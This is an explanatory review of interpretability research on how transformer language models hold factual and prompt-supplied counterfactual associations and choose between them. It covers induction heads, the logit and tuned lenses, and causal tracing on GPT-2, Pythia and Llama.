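# Where transformers hold factual and counterfactual associations, and how they choose between them

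## What a transformer does with a factual prompt, and two meanings of "stored"

In language model research, a factual association is a link a model learned in training between a thing and one of its attributes, such as between the iPhone and its developer, Apple. A counterfactual association is a false link of the same form, such as between the iPhone and Google. If someone states the false link in a prompt and then asks for the attribute, the true and false answers compete, and the model can output only one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, use this conflict to study how a model recalls facts from training and copies from the prompt in a single run.

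The models in question are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, built their study of the conflict on prompts of this kind:

> Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by

The model continues with "Apple", the factual token, if it relies on its training, and with "Google", the counterfactual token, if it relies on the prompt. "Counterfactual" here is unrelated to counterfactuals in causal analysis. Both labels come from the dataset behind the prompts. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a reproduction of this and related work, keeps them for consistency but acknowledges that "correct" and "incorrect" might have been more accurate.

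### The prompt, position by position

A transformer operates on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). A preceding space can change how a word is split into tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token when a space precedes it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when none does. In the iPhone prompt, "Google" follows a space, as the model's answer would, so copying it means producing the same token that appears in the prompt. The subject of a prompt can span several tokens, as the name "Space Needle" does.

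| Text | Role in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Redefine: | premise word |
| iPhone | subject position, first mention |
| was developed by | relation |
| Google | attribute position |
| iPhone | subject position, second mention |
| was developed | relation |
| by | end of the relation, and last position |

The model predicts the next token from the last position. In GPT and related models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The first "iPhone" therefore can't draw on "Google", which comes later, but the second "iPhone" can, and the final "by" can draw on the whole prompt.

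### From tokens to a prediction

The computation starts with a lookup. For the token at each position $i$ the model takes a vector $x_i^0$ from a learned table, the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model of 2019 with 117 million parameters, the vector has 768 entries and then passes through 12 layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the larger model that Ortu and colleagues examined, it has 4,096 entries and passes through 32. Every layer adds two things to it:

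$$x^l = x^{l-1} + a^l + m^l$$

Here $a^l$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small feedforward network. The running vector $x$ is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative, as Elhage and colleagues point out.

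In GPT-2, the MLP block receives the stream with the attention output already added. Some other models, such as GPT-J, run the two blocks in parallel on the same input. The sum has the same form in both cases.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as

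$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j\, W_V W_O$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights for a given $i$ are positive and add up to one. The head takes the vector at each earlier position, transforms it with the matrix $W_V W_O$, and adds the weighted result to the stream at position $i$. In short, heads move information between positions. A separate pair of matrices sets the attention weights, so the question of where a head attends is independent of the question of what it writes once it attends there. This has a practical consequence for anyone inspecting the iPhone prompt. A head at the final "by" may put nearly all of its weight on "Google" and still lower the score of "Google", if its output matrix happens to work that way. A map of attention weights cannot settle which answer a head supports.

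An MLP block acts on one position at a time and computes $g(x W_{in}) W_{out}$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. Ferrando and colleagues describe a 2021 interpretation by Geva and colleagues of this formula as a key-value memory, in which each column of $W_{in}$ detects a pattern in the incoming vector and the matching row of $W_{out}$ is the vector that the block adds when the pattern is present. An MLP block at "iPhone" could thus respond to the product's name by adding a vector that favours "Apple", but attention has to carry that vector to the end of the prompt.

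After the last layer the model multiplies the stream at the last position by an output projection, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product contains one number for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2, and these numbers are the logits. A softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. Between any two tokens only the difference in logits matters:

$$\frac{P(\text{Google})}{P(\text{Apple})} = e^{\,\text{logit}(\text{Google}) - \text{logit}(\text{Apple})}$$

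A lead of one makes "Google" about 2.7 times as probable as "Apple", and a lead of three about 20 times.

The final stream is a sum and the output projection is linear, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for every component that wrote to the last position. In GPT-2 small, these components are 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and the original embedding, which give 157 terms if constant biases are left out. Each term measures how much its component contributed to the logit for "Google" or "Apple". The split is exact only if the layer normalisation scale is held fixed, because the model rescales the stream before the projection by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The terms also cover only direct contributions. If a head in layer 3 changes the vector at "iPhone" and so alters what later heads pick up there, that effect has no term of its own.

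### Copying by induction heads

The counterfactual answer has an obvious source in a mechanism discovered before any of the work on factual conflict. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and named its main component the induction head. If the current token occurred before, the head promotes the token that came after it last time, so it completes [A][B] … [A] with [B].

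The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the iPhone prompt it would run as follows.

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes some information about that earlier token into the stream. The vector at "Google" now carries a trace of "by".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "by" compares its own token with these traces. The trace at "Google" matches, so the head puts its attention there.
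3. The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, which is "Google".

Some induction heads match further back than one token, and for these the evidence is even stronger because the whole phrase "iPhone was developed by" recurs. None of the steps uses the word "Redefine" or requires any knowledge of phones or companies. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by running a model on repeated sequences of random tokens and picking out the heads that attend to the token after the earlier match and raise its logit.

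It is less certain how far induction heads explain copying in large models. When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in small models, the models lost much of their ability to predict later tokens from earlier ones. For large models with MLP blocks, they describe their evidence as correlational. Models also usually have several induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), a study of networks with a built-in copying component, counts 13 to 15 in ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters and 4 in its own design, where the built-in component takes over the copying.

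*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies a second type, concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words rather than single tokens. With the token-level heads disabled, the models tested paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. So "Google" may reach the end of the prompt by more than one kind of copying.

### Two meanings of "stored"

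The literature uses "stored" in two senses. An association can be stored in the weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same across prompts. It can also be stored in the activations, the vectors that the model computes at each position during one run.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) separate the two meanings of "stored" in their experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first intervene on activations to see which ones matter for recalling a fact, then separately modify weights to learn how the fact is "stored in weights". Other researchers use the word more loosely. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, discuss the claim that factual information is "stored in the subject position". That claim can only be about activations, because a layer applies the same weights at every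 position.

The two answers to the iPhone prompt differ in this respect. "Apple" appears nowhere in the text, so if the model recalls that Apple developed the iPhone, the link comes from the weights. During the run, the link may also appear in the activations, for example as a vector at "iPhone" that favours "Apple". But it may not appear there in any legible form, because attention could carry only the product's identity to the last position, where an MLP block could supply the company.

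The link between the iPhone and Google exists only in the prompt. Running a prompt changes no weights, and yet transformers, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, put it, can "acquire and apply novel associations" from the input alone. The weights do contribute something, namely the general machinery for copying, but the same machinery would serve for Nokia or Toyota. (A false association can get into the weights too, if training texts contradict one another or if somebody edits the weights on purpose. Memory and prompt are then no longer the two sides of the conflict.)

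A researcher who finds that the vector at some position favours "Apple" knows that the vector carries the answer, but not which weights produced it. Later layers receive the residual stream and attention heads copy information between positions, so an association stored in one layer's weights can leave traces at several positions and in every later layer.

Finding "Google" in the vector at the attribute position does not show that the model has connected Google with the iPhone. That vector starts out as the embedding of "Google", before any layer has run, so the counterfactual token can almost always be found there. An induction head that matches on "by" alone would output "Google" without any such connection, and it is quite possible that on prompts like this one a "counterfactual association" is often just a token that a head can copy.

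### CounterFact and the "Redefine" prompts

These prompts are built from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues compiled to test edits to a model's weights. They wanted false statements to which a model initially assigns much lower probability than the true ones, so that a successful edit would require a substantial change. The dataset has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects.

Each record starts from a fact in the form (subject, relation, object), which Meng and colleagues took from ParaRel, a collection of facts with paraphrased prompt templates. They added a false object, sampled from the objects ParaRel lists for the same relation, so the false answer is of the right type. In an example quoted by Dotsinski and colleagues, "Wallmerod, a town in" has "Germany" as its true continuation and "Belgium" as its false one. The records also contain paraphrases and prompts about related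 subjects, to check whether an edit carries over to new wordings and leaves neighbouring facts unchanged.

Ortu and colleagues needed only the basic prompt and the two objects. They kept records in which the attribute is a single token and in which the model, given the plain prompt without any false statement, completes it correctly. From what remained they drew 10,000 examples for each of their two models, though Dotsinski and colleagues later found that only 5,179 of the GPT-2 examples and 9,137 of the Pythia examples meet the second condition. They then put each record into one template:

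> Redefine: {subject} {relation} {counterfactual token}. {subject} {relation}

Campregher and colleagues cite another prompt made from the template: "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". One version of the data also marks which tokens make up the subject. This lets researchers average separately over subject positions and attribute positions across thousands of prompts of different lengths.

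The filter for single-token answers reduces the comparison to two logits at one position. The other filter is needed because, if the model could not already recall the fact, an answer of "Google" would not be evidence of how a prompt overrides memory.

The template makes the model's answer hard to interpret, though. It repeats the sentence word for word, which is the ideal input for an induction head, and it opens with a word that a reader would take as an instruction to accept the new statement. If the model answers "Google", it may have followed the instruction or merely completed a repeated string. Distinguishing the two requires evidence from inside the model or from other wordings.

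Such prompts raise three questions for experiments. The first is where each answer is present, meaning the positions and layers where the activations favour "Apple" or "Google", and for "Apple" also the weights that hold the association. The second is how the answer gets to the final "by". Attention must carry something there, but it could be the finished answer or just the name of the subject. The third is what selects between the two answers once both are available. A component can help "Apple" by raising its logit or by lowering that of "Google". Only the difference between the two logits affects which answer wins, so the model's output alone can't show which of these happened.

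## Reading the competing answers from hidden states, layer by layer

The output projection $W_U$ normally runs once per prediction, on the finished vector at the last position. But the residual stream has the same number of entries after every layer, so a researcher can multiply any intermediate vector by $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), which studied GPT-2, named this technique the logit lens. On the iPhone prompt, it gives logits for "Apple" and "Google" at every position after every layer, which makes it the most direct way to look for the two answers.

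### The lens and the counterfactual margin

For the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the reading is

$$\text{lens}(x_i^l) = \text{norm}(x_i^l)\, W_U$$

where norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before its real output. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, make clear what this leaves out by writing the model's actual output in terms of the same vector:

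$$\text{logits}_i = \text{norm}\Big(x_i^l + \sum_{k>l} (a_i^k + m_i^k)\Big)\, W_U$$

The lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero, so a reading from the middle of the network is the output the model would give if those layers added nothing.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. All the numbers in it are invented, and it ignores normalisation. Suppose the stream has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (2, 0) for "Apple", (1, 2) for "Google" and (3, 1) for "the". The logit of a token is the product of its output vector with the stream. One layer then changes the readings at the final "by" like this:

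| Stage | Stream | Apple | Google | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layer | (2, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |
| After the attention block adds (0, 1) | (2, 1.5) | 4 | 5 | 7.5 |
| After the MLP block adds (0.5, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |

"Apple" leads "Google" by one before the layer and trails by half a point after it. To see which block did this, one can project each block's own output instead of the whole stream. Ortu and colleagues subtract the two logits that a block adds and call the result $\Delta_{\text{cofa}}$, the counterfactual margin:

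$$\Delta_{\text{cofa}} = \text{BlockLogit}(\text{Google}) - \text{BlockLogit}(\text{Apple})$$

A block's margin is positive if it pushed the model towards the prompt's answer and negative if it pushed the model towards the remembered answer. In the example, the attention block has a margin of +2 and the MLP block has a margin of −0.5, which add up to the 1.5 points by which the gap moved.

In the same example, the MLP block raises the logit of "Apple" from 4 to 5, but the probability of "Apple" falls from 2.7% to 1.7% because the block raises the logit of "the" by more. A rising logit alone therefore does not show that a token is becoming more probable. This matters because many of the published results are raw logits.

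### What GPT-2 small shows at each position

Ortu and colleagues took lens readings at every position of their 10,000 "Redefine" prompts and averaged them. They number the layers of GPT-2 small from 0 to 11. In the early layers, the factual token scores highest at the subject positions. The first MLP block contributes by raising the factual token's average logit from 0.38 to 0.74 at the subject's first mention and from 0.9 to 1.93 at its second. The counterfactual token scores highest in those layers at the attribute position, where the prompt states it.

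In the late layers, the high scores occur at positions where the model has to predict the attribute. For the factual token, "Apple", these include the "by" just before "Google" in the first sentence. The vector there depends only on "Redefine: iPhone was developed by", which contains no attribute to copy, so a high score for "Apple" comes from ordinary recall.

At the final "by", where both answers are available, their logits start below 1 and climb steadily to around 15. A clear gap opens only after the fifth layer, in favour of the counterfactual token, and it widens from there. At the output, the counterfactual token is more probable than the factual one in 96% of the prompts, and in most of them it has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. (One sentence in the paper names the factual token as the one that dominates in 96% of examples. The rest of the paper contradicts it, and it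 is evidently a slip.)

The climb from 1 to 15 is not informative in itself because, as in the toy case, both logits could rise along with everything else. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the GPT-2 experiments with softmax-normalised logits as an additional measure, which removes any rise common to all tokens. They too found that the competition emerges mainly in the later layers. The small numbers at the subject are harder to interpret, because an average logit of 0.74 for "Apple" means little without the scores of the other 50,000 tokens at the same position.

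### Attention blocks and MLP blocks

At the last position, the counterfactual margins of the attention and MLP blocks are close to zero in layers 0 to 4. The attention blocks have larger margins than the MLP blocks in almost every later layer, though their margins vary widely across prompts. Dotsinski and colleagues reran the analysis and found peaks of about 1.3 for the attention blocks, in layers 7 and 9, and about 0.7 for the MLP blocks.

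The last attention block instead favors the factual answer, with a margin of about −0.8. Ortu and colleagues suggest that factual information may arrive at the last position in the final layers. The block could also produce this margin by lowering the score for "Google", and their analysis of individual heads suggests that it does.

These margins show which block delivers an answer to the last position, but not which component produced it. They are therefore not enough to conclude that attention decides the contest and that MLP blocks hardly matter. "Google" exists only in the prompt, so attention has to bring it to the last position, and every successful copy adds to attention's measured contribution. If an early MLP block wrote "Apple" into the vector at "iPhone" and a later head carried it to "by", that contribution would also be attributed to the head's attention block.

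### The false word at its own position

The input token at the attribute position is "Google", and GPT-2's design makes the lens return it there almost automatically. As nostalgebraist explains, the model uses the same matrix for input and output. Each token's initial vector is a row of this matrix, and the matrix's transpose turns vectors back into token scores at the end.

Write $w_t$ for the row that belongs to token $t$. If one leaves aside normalisation and the information about position that GPT-2 adds, the vector at the attribute position before any layer has run is $w_{\text{Google}}$. The lens then gives each token the score

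$$w_{\text{Google}} \cdot w_t$$

The score for "Google" is the squared length of its own vector, which other tokens' scores will rarely match. According to nostalgebraist, the reading at this stage puts nearly all the probability on the input token. "Google" would therefore score highly at its own position even in a shopping list.

In GPT-2, the first layer changes the vector abruptly, and the input token usually drops in the ranking, often into the hundreds or thousands. Some tokens survive much better. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", nostalgebraist found that the word "plasma" stayed well preserved at its first occurrence. He guesses, with doubts, that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. Ortu and colleagues report something similar for the counterfactual token at the attribute position, where it ranks among the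 20 most likely tokens in the first five layers and between 20th and 70th towards the end.

"Google" should gradually lose rank there, since the model has to predict what follows it, in this case a full stop. But the word loses notably little rank, which fits an account in which it stays available for copying. To show that the model has linked Google with the iPhone, one would want to compare the reading with one taken at "Google" in a sentence about something else, or to find "Google" at a position where it is not the input. The second "iPhone" is such a position, and the model can use the whole first sentence there. In the early layers, however, Ortu and colleagues found the counterfactual token better encoded at the attribute position than at the subject.

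Belrose and colleagues found the same echo in BLOOM and OPT 125M, two models from other developers. In both, the top token under the logit lens is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The calculation above applies only to models that share one matrix for input and output, so a high score for the input token in a model with separate matrices would need another explanation.

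### Answers inside the subject's name

The echo also casts doubt on the other half of the finding, that the factual answer sits at the subject, because some subjects contain the answer. In a prompt about "Microsoft Office 2007", the factual token is "Microsoft", so the lens would pick it up at a subject position whether or not the model recalled anything. A subject like "iPhone", which does not contain the word "Apple", avoids this problem.

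Campregher and colleagues found that the answer is part of the subject's name in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, so the iPhone example belongs to the minority. In the Pythia set the share is less than half as large. Each set was meant to contain only questions that its model can answer. Campregher and colleagues suspect that this caused the difference, because GPT-2 small stores fewer facts and so more of the questions it answers correctly need no factual knowledge.

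| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the original set | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Model's top answer is the factual token when the prompt has no false statement | 5,179 | 9,137 |
| Factual token is part of the subject's name | 6,229 | 2,855 |
| Prompts in the set that Dotsinski and colleagues refiltered | 6,098 | 10,697 |

Dotsinski and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the GPT-2 prompts into 26 subject areas. They found that two areas, "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics", account for more than half of the prompts. Nearly all prompts in these two areas ask which company makes a product, and the product names mostly begin with the company's name, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Nintendo DS Lite". The lens readings for these areas look like the published ones. In "Arts and Entertainment", where prompts tend to ask about a celebrity's citizenship or a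 film's original language, neither answer is strong at the subject position. Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that the role of the subject position is spurious and does not extend to prompts that don't reveal the answer.

This seems right for the averages, although the first MLP block's contribution is still a little puzzling. An echo of the input should be present before that block runs, yet the block roughly doubled the reading. It may write "Apple" at the "iPhone" position, or it may only strengthen "Microsoft" at the "Microsoft" position. An average over both types of prompt can't show which.

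Pythia-6.9B shows no subject effect. In the readings by Dotsinski and colleagues, the subject positions score notably lower at every layer than the other positions plotted. They point out that the original paper's figure for Pythia does not show the effect either. The factual token is strongest at the relation in the first sentence, especially at its last token. At these positions, the model has not yet reached "Google" and is building up its prediction of the developer. More than a quarter of the Pythia prompts contain the answer in the subject's name, so an answer leaked this way evidently does not show up under the lens in every model.

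As the table's second row shows, the faulty filter left nearly half of the GPT-2 prompts with no correct answer for the false statement to override. To fix this, Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and kept, for each model, only the prompts that it completes correctly without the false statement and completes with one of the two competing answers when the statement is added. On the resulting 6,098 prompts, GPT-2 gave the counterfactual answer 5,794 times (95%). The original figure was 96%, so the faulty filter made almost no difference to the main result. The findings about late layers and attention blocks also held. However, refiltering doesn't remove the prompts with leaked names, and it may even raise their share if Campregher and colleagues are right about why GPT-2 answers them correctly.

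### Larger and newer models

In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, Dotsinski and colleagues found that the logits of both answers are fairly low up to about layer 17 and then rise. Attention blocks again have larger margins than MLP blocks, but the margins are smaller than in GPT-2 and spread over more layers. Ortu and colleagues found that the factual token prevailed more often in Pythia, in about 30% of prompts compared with 4% for GPT-2.

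Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 Meta model similar in size to Pythia-6.9B, shows a stranger pattern. The lens detects almost no trace of either answer in the first 15 layers. Both answers slowly become more readable until layer 20, and from there the pattern begins to resemble Pythia's. The attention and MLP blocks show almost no margin until about layer 23. The last layer then supplies roughly half of each token's final logit. The factual answer is readable at the last token of the relation, as in Pythia, and the counterfactual answer is readable at its own position.

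Dotsinski and colleagues suspect that the logit lens is unreliable for larger models, though this would not explain why Pythia, at a similar size, is easier to read. They also leave open whether Llama spreads its work more evenly across less specialised early attention heads. They find the jump in the last layer even harder to explain. It could be less dramatic than it looks, because both logits rise together and a shared rise does not affect which answer wins. Belrose and colleagues observed in other models that hidden-state statistics often change sharply at the final layer. If they also do so in Llama, a lens built for the final layer could understate everything before it.

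Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Memory vs. Context?*, applying the logit lens to 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Their prompts give a false capital and then ask for the real one, for example "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". These prompts avoid several weaknesses of the "Redefine" set. They don't instruct the model to accept the false statement, the question does not repeat that statement word for word, and few countries are named after their capitals.

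At the last position and after each layer, Fouilhé and colleagues read off the log-probability of the first token of each answer and took the difference:

$$\Delta_l = \log P(\text{London}) - \log P(\text{Warsaw})$$

This equals the difference between the two logits, so any shift that affects all tokens' logits equally cancels out. They averaged it over 500 prompts in each of four conditions: with and without 128 tokens of unrelated prose before the question, and with the false statement either asserted or negated ("is not London"). In all the model families, the answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network. In GPT-2 small, the second half begins at layer 6, the same layer where Ortu and colleagues saw the gap appear.

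This agreement is the lens's most solid result on the conflict. It holds across two prompt styles and across models trained years apart, including both models that mostly answer from memory and models that mostly follow the prompt. But it concerns only the last position. Fouilhé and colleagues didn't take readings at the subject or where the false answer appears.

### Why early layers can look blank

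If the answers separate only in late layers, the model may be choosing between them late, or the logit lens may be unable to read early layers. nostalgebraist noticed in the original post that early layers sometimes decode to nonsense. In the plasma example, the repeated phrase made the next word obvious, yet "plasma" appeared at the last position only in the very last layers of a 48-layer GPT-2. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that rare tokens dominate the early readings. It attributes this to failed decoding, because most of the vocabulary is rare tokens and a lens that picks more or less at random will mostly pick those.

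Belrose and colleagues trace the failure to two assumptions in the formula. The lens replaces everything that the later layers add with zero. If those layers add something on average, whatever the prompt, the vector at layer 5 reaches the output projection without that contribution, and the reading leans towards certain tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, they measured a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the smallest Pythia model they compared, with 160 million parameters, differs from the 12-billion-parameter one by only 0.0068 bits.

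The lens also depends on a direction in the stream meaning the same thing in every layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of hidden states (how their entries vary together) across the layers of Pythia 12B and found that it drifts steadily with depth. A few entries with very large variance appear at one layer and dominate from there on. An early vector may therefore encode "Apple" along a direction that $W_U$ does not map to "Apple".

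Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a learned correction before the usual reading:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x^l) = \text{lens}(x^l A_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ approximates the average contribution of the skipped layers, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training on ordinary text adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output at the same position. The resulting readings have much lower bias than those of the logit lens and lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly predictions fit the actual text) at every depth of the Pythia models.

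*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) shows how much the choice of lens can change a finding about layers. It follows a model as it completes "best" with its opposite, "worst". The raw lens showed the relevant machinery only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens showed it six layers earlier and raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. In that model, the middle layers identified the abstract task, a superlative and its antonym, and the last layers selected the word. "After layer 5" in GPT-2 and "the second half" in the 31 models are therefore best read as the latest points at which the answers diverge, since earlier layers could hold a preference in a form that the raw lens misses. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest using the tuned lens to find out what the early layers of Llama are doing.

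An experiment by Belrose and colleagues comes close to the conflict between prompt and memory. They gave models a series of worked examples with incorrect labels, followed by a new case to classify, and read the answer from each layer. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, accuracy peaked at around 0.4 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the output as the false examples took effect. The final ranking of answers therefore need not hold at every layer. This does not show that "Apple" leads for a while in GPT-2, because the experiment tested classification labels rather than facts about phones.

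### What a better lens still cannot settle

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can turn any early clue that correlates with that output into a prediction of it. For example, if an early vector at the last position encodes only that the text is repeating itself, a tuned lens could learn to favour the repeated word before any head has fetched it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that the learned corrections may hide intermediate steps and produce readings that resemble the final answer. It cites evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. Belrose and colleagues checked whether their lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found that directions in the stream that strongly affect the lens also tend to strongly affect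 the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They measured this on ordinary text, not on prompts with a planted falsehood.

A tuned lens has the wrong training target for the subject position. At "iPhone", the model's output is a prediction of the next word, "was", so the lens learns to extract that word. It isn't trained to extract "Apple", which the model doesn't need to predict until three tokens later.

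A method from 2026, the Jacobian lens, addresses this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced it, replaces the learned correction with a matrix of average effects:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Each entry measures how a small change to the vector at position $t$ shifts the final vector at that position or a later one, averaged over positions and over a thousand ordinary texts. Because later positions count, a reading at "iPhone" could contain words that the model is likely to produce later. However, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the readings are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In GPT-2 small, that third would include the layers where the subject effect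 appeared. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the method failed to replicate on GPT-2.

No correction enables these lenses to show which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information on which the model relies may never appear as a top-ranked token. In GPT-2, a high score for "Apple" at the subject could be a by-product that no later head reads. In Pythia, the scores at the subject are low, but the vector there could still identify the product, and the recall of "Apple" could depend entirely on it. Telling these cases apart requires changing the vector and checking whether the answer changes.

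## Replacing activations to find where a remembered fact takes effect

Activation patching is the usual way to test how an internal vector affects a model's answer. A researcher saves the vector from one run, inserts it at the same place in another run and measures how far the output shifts. Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing to find where a model's recall of a fact depends on the subject of the prompt. Much of the later work on factual recall builds on or disputes their result.

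### Causal tracing in three runs

The example prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". The method runs the model on this prompt three times.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector at every position after every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens ("Space Needle") before the first layer. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. The model has now lost much of the information about the subject and will probably give a different answer.
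3. In the restored run, the input is again noisy, but at one position and layer the researchers overwrite the vector with the one from the clean run. Everything downstream then works with this one clean vector among many corrupted ones.

Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is what the noise costs:

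$$TE = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect of the vector at position $i$ and layer $l$ is what its restoration wins back:

$$IE = P_{*,\ \text{clean } x_i^l}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues ran this on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used 1,000 factual statements that the model completes correctly. A completion counted as correct if the right answer came before any other capitalised word in the generated text, which is a fairly loose standard. The right answer's average probability in the clean run was only 27.0%. Noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the token embeddings lowered this to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. With noise of one standard deviation, the total effect was very small, so there was little to restore.

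Two regions of the network had large indirect effects. One, the late site, is at the last position in the last layers. Nobody would be surprised by this, since the final vector there determines the output and restoring it always brings back the full score. The other, the early site, is at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, in layer 15, won back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix gives an average score of 15.0% for what seems to be the same restoration, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

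The researchers also restored attention and MLP outputs separately to distinguish their effects. Restoring one block's output at a time had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs from ten neighbouring layers together.

| What they restored | Position | Peak average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector, one layer | Last subject token | 8.7 points, layer 15 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 6.6 points, centred on layer 17 |
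| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last position | about 8 points, centred on layer 32 |

Restoring the vector at the subject in layer 5 also gives every later MLP block at that position a cleaner input, and the effect may depend on what those blocks do with it. To test this, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at that position in the corrupted run and held them at those values while they restored the vector. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Apparently the middle MLP blocks add something that later computation depends on, and a vector taken from above them already includes it. Freezing the attention blocks in the same way produced no such change.

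Meng and colleagues hypothesized from this that the middle MLP blocks receive a vector that identifies the subject and add remembered properties to it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact, and later tested this by editing weights.

Some individual cases differ from the average pattern. For the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", "Electric" hardly matters. The prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on the word "Madame", which suggests a guess more than a recalled fact. The larger models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX showed the same overall pattern, but attention had a stronger effect in the first layers at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues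 suggest that because these models have fewer layers than GPT-2 XL, they must combine the parts of a name within a layer or two.

None of these prompts contains a false answer that the model could copy, and the experiment tracks only the probability of the true answer. Causal tracing therefore addresses how a model gets from "iPhone was developed by" to "Apple", but not what happens when an earlier sentence contains the competing answer "Google". Running it unchanged on the "Redefine" prompts would be awkward, because noise on "iPhone" would remove the cue for recall and would probably also disturb the induction heads that match the whole repeated phrase, making both answers less likely.

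### Noise, metrics and windows

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL but swapped the subject for a similar one with the same number of tokens, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in". They assembled 145 pairs of prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time at the last subject token. Adding noise to the subject gave a clear peak around layer 16, while swapping the subject gave a barely noticeable one. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

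They suspect that noise, besides hiding the subject, may stop later components from working normally, because no text produces such embeddings and the components receive inputs unlike anything in training. The evidence, which they call tentative, comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small is given text about John and Mary and has to complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary". The heads that copy the right name normally give it 0.58 of their attention, but under noise they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that steer them fully recovered the prediction when the input had been corrupted by swapping names, but only about half of it when the input had been corrupted with noise.

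This suggests that noise is unreliable, but it doesn't explain why noise would raise the MLP peak in particular. Zhang and Nanda do not call the original result an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J they found that swapping tokens produced a sharper peak than adding noise did.

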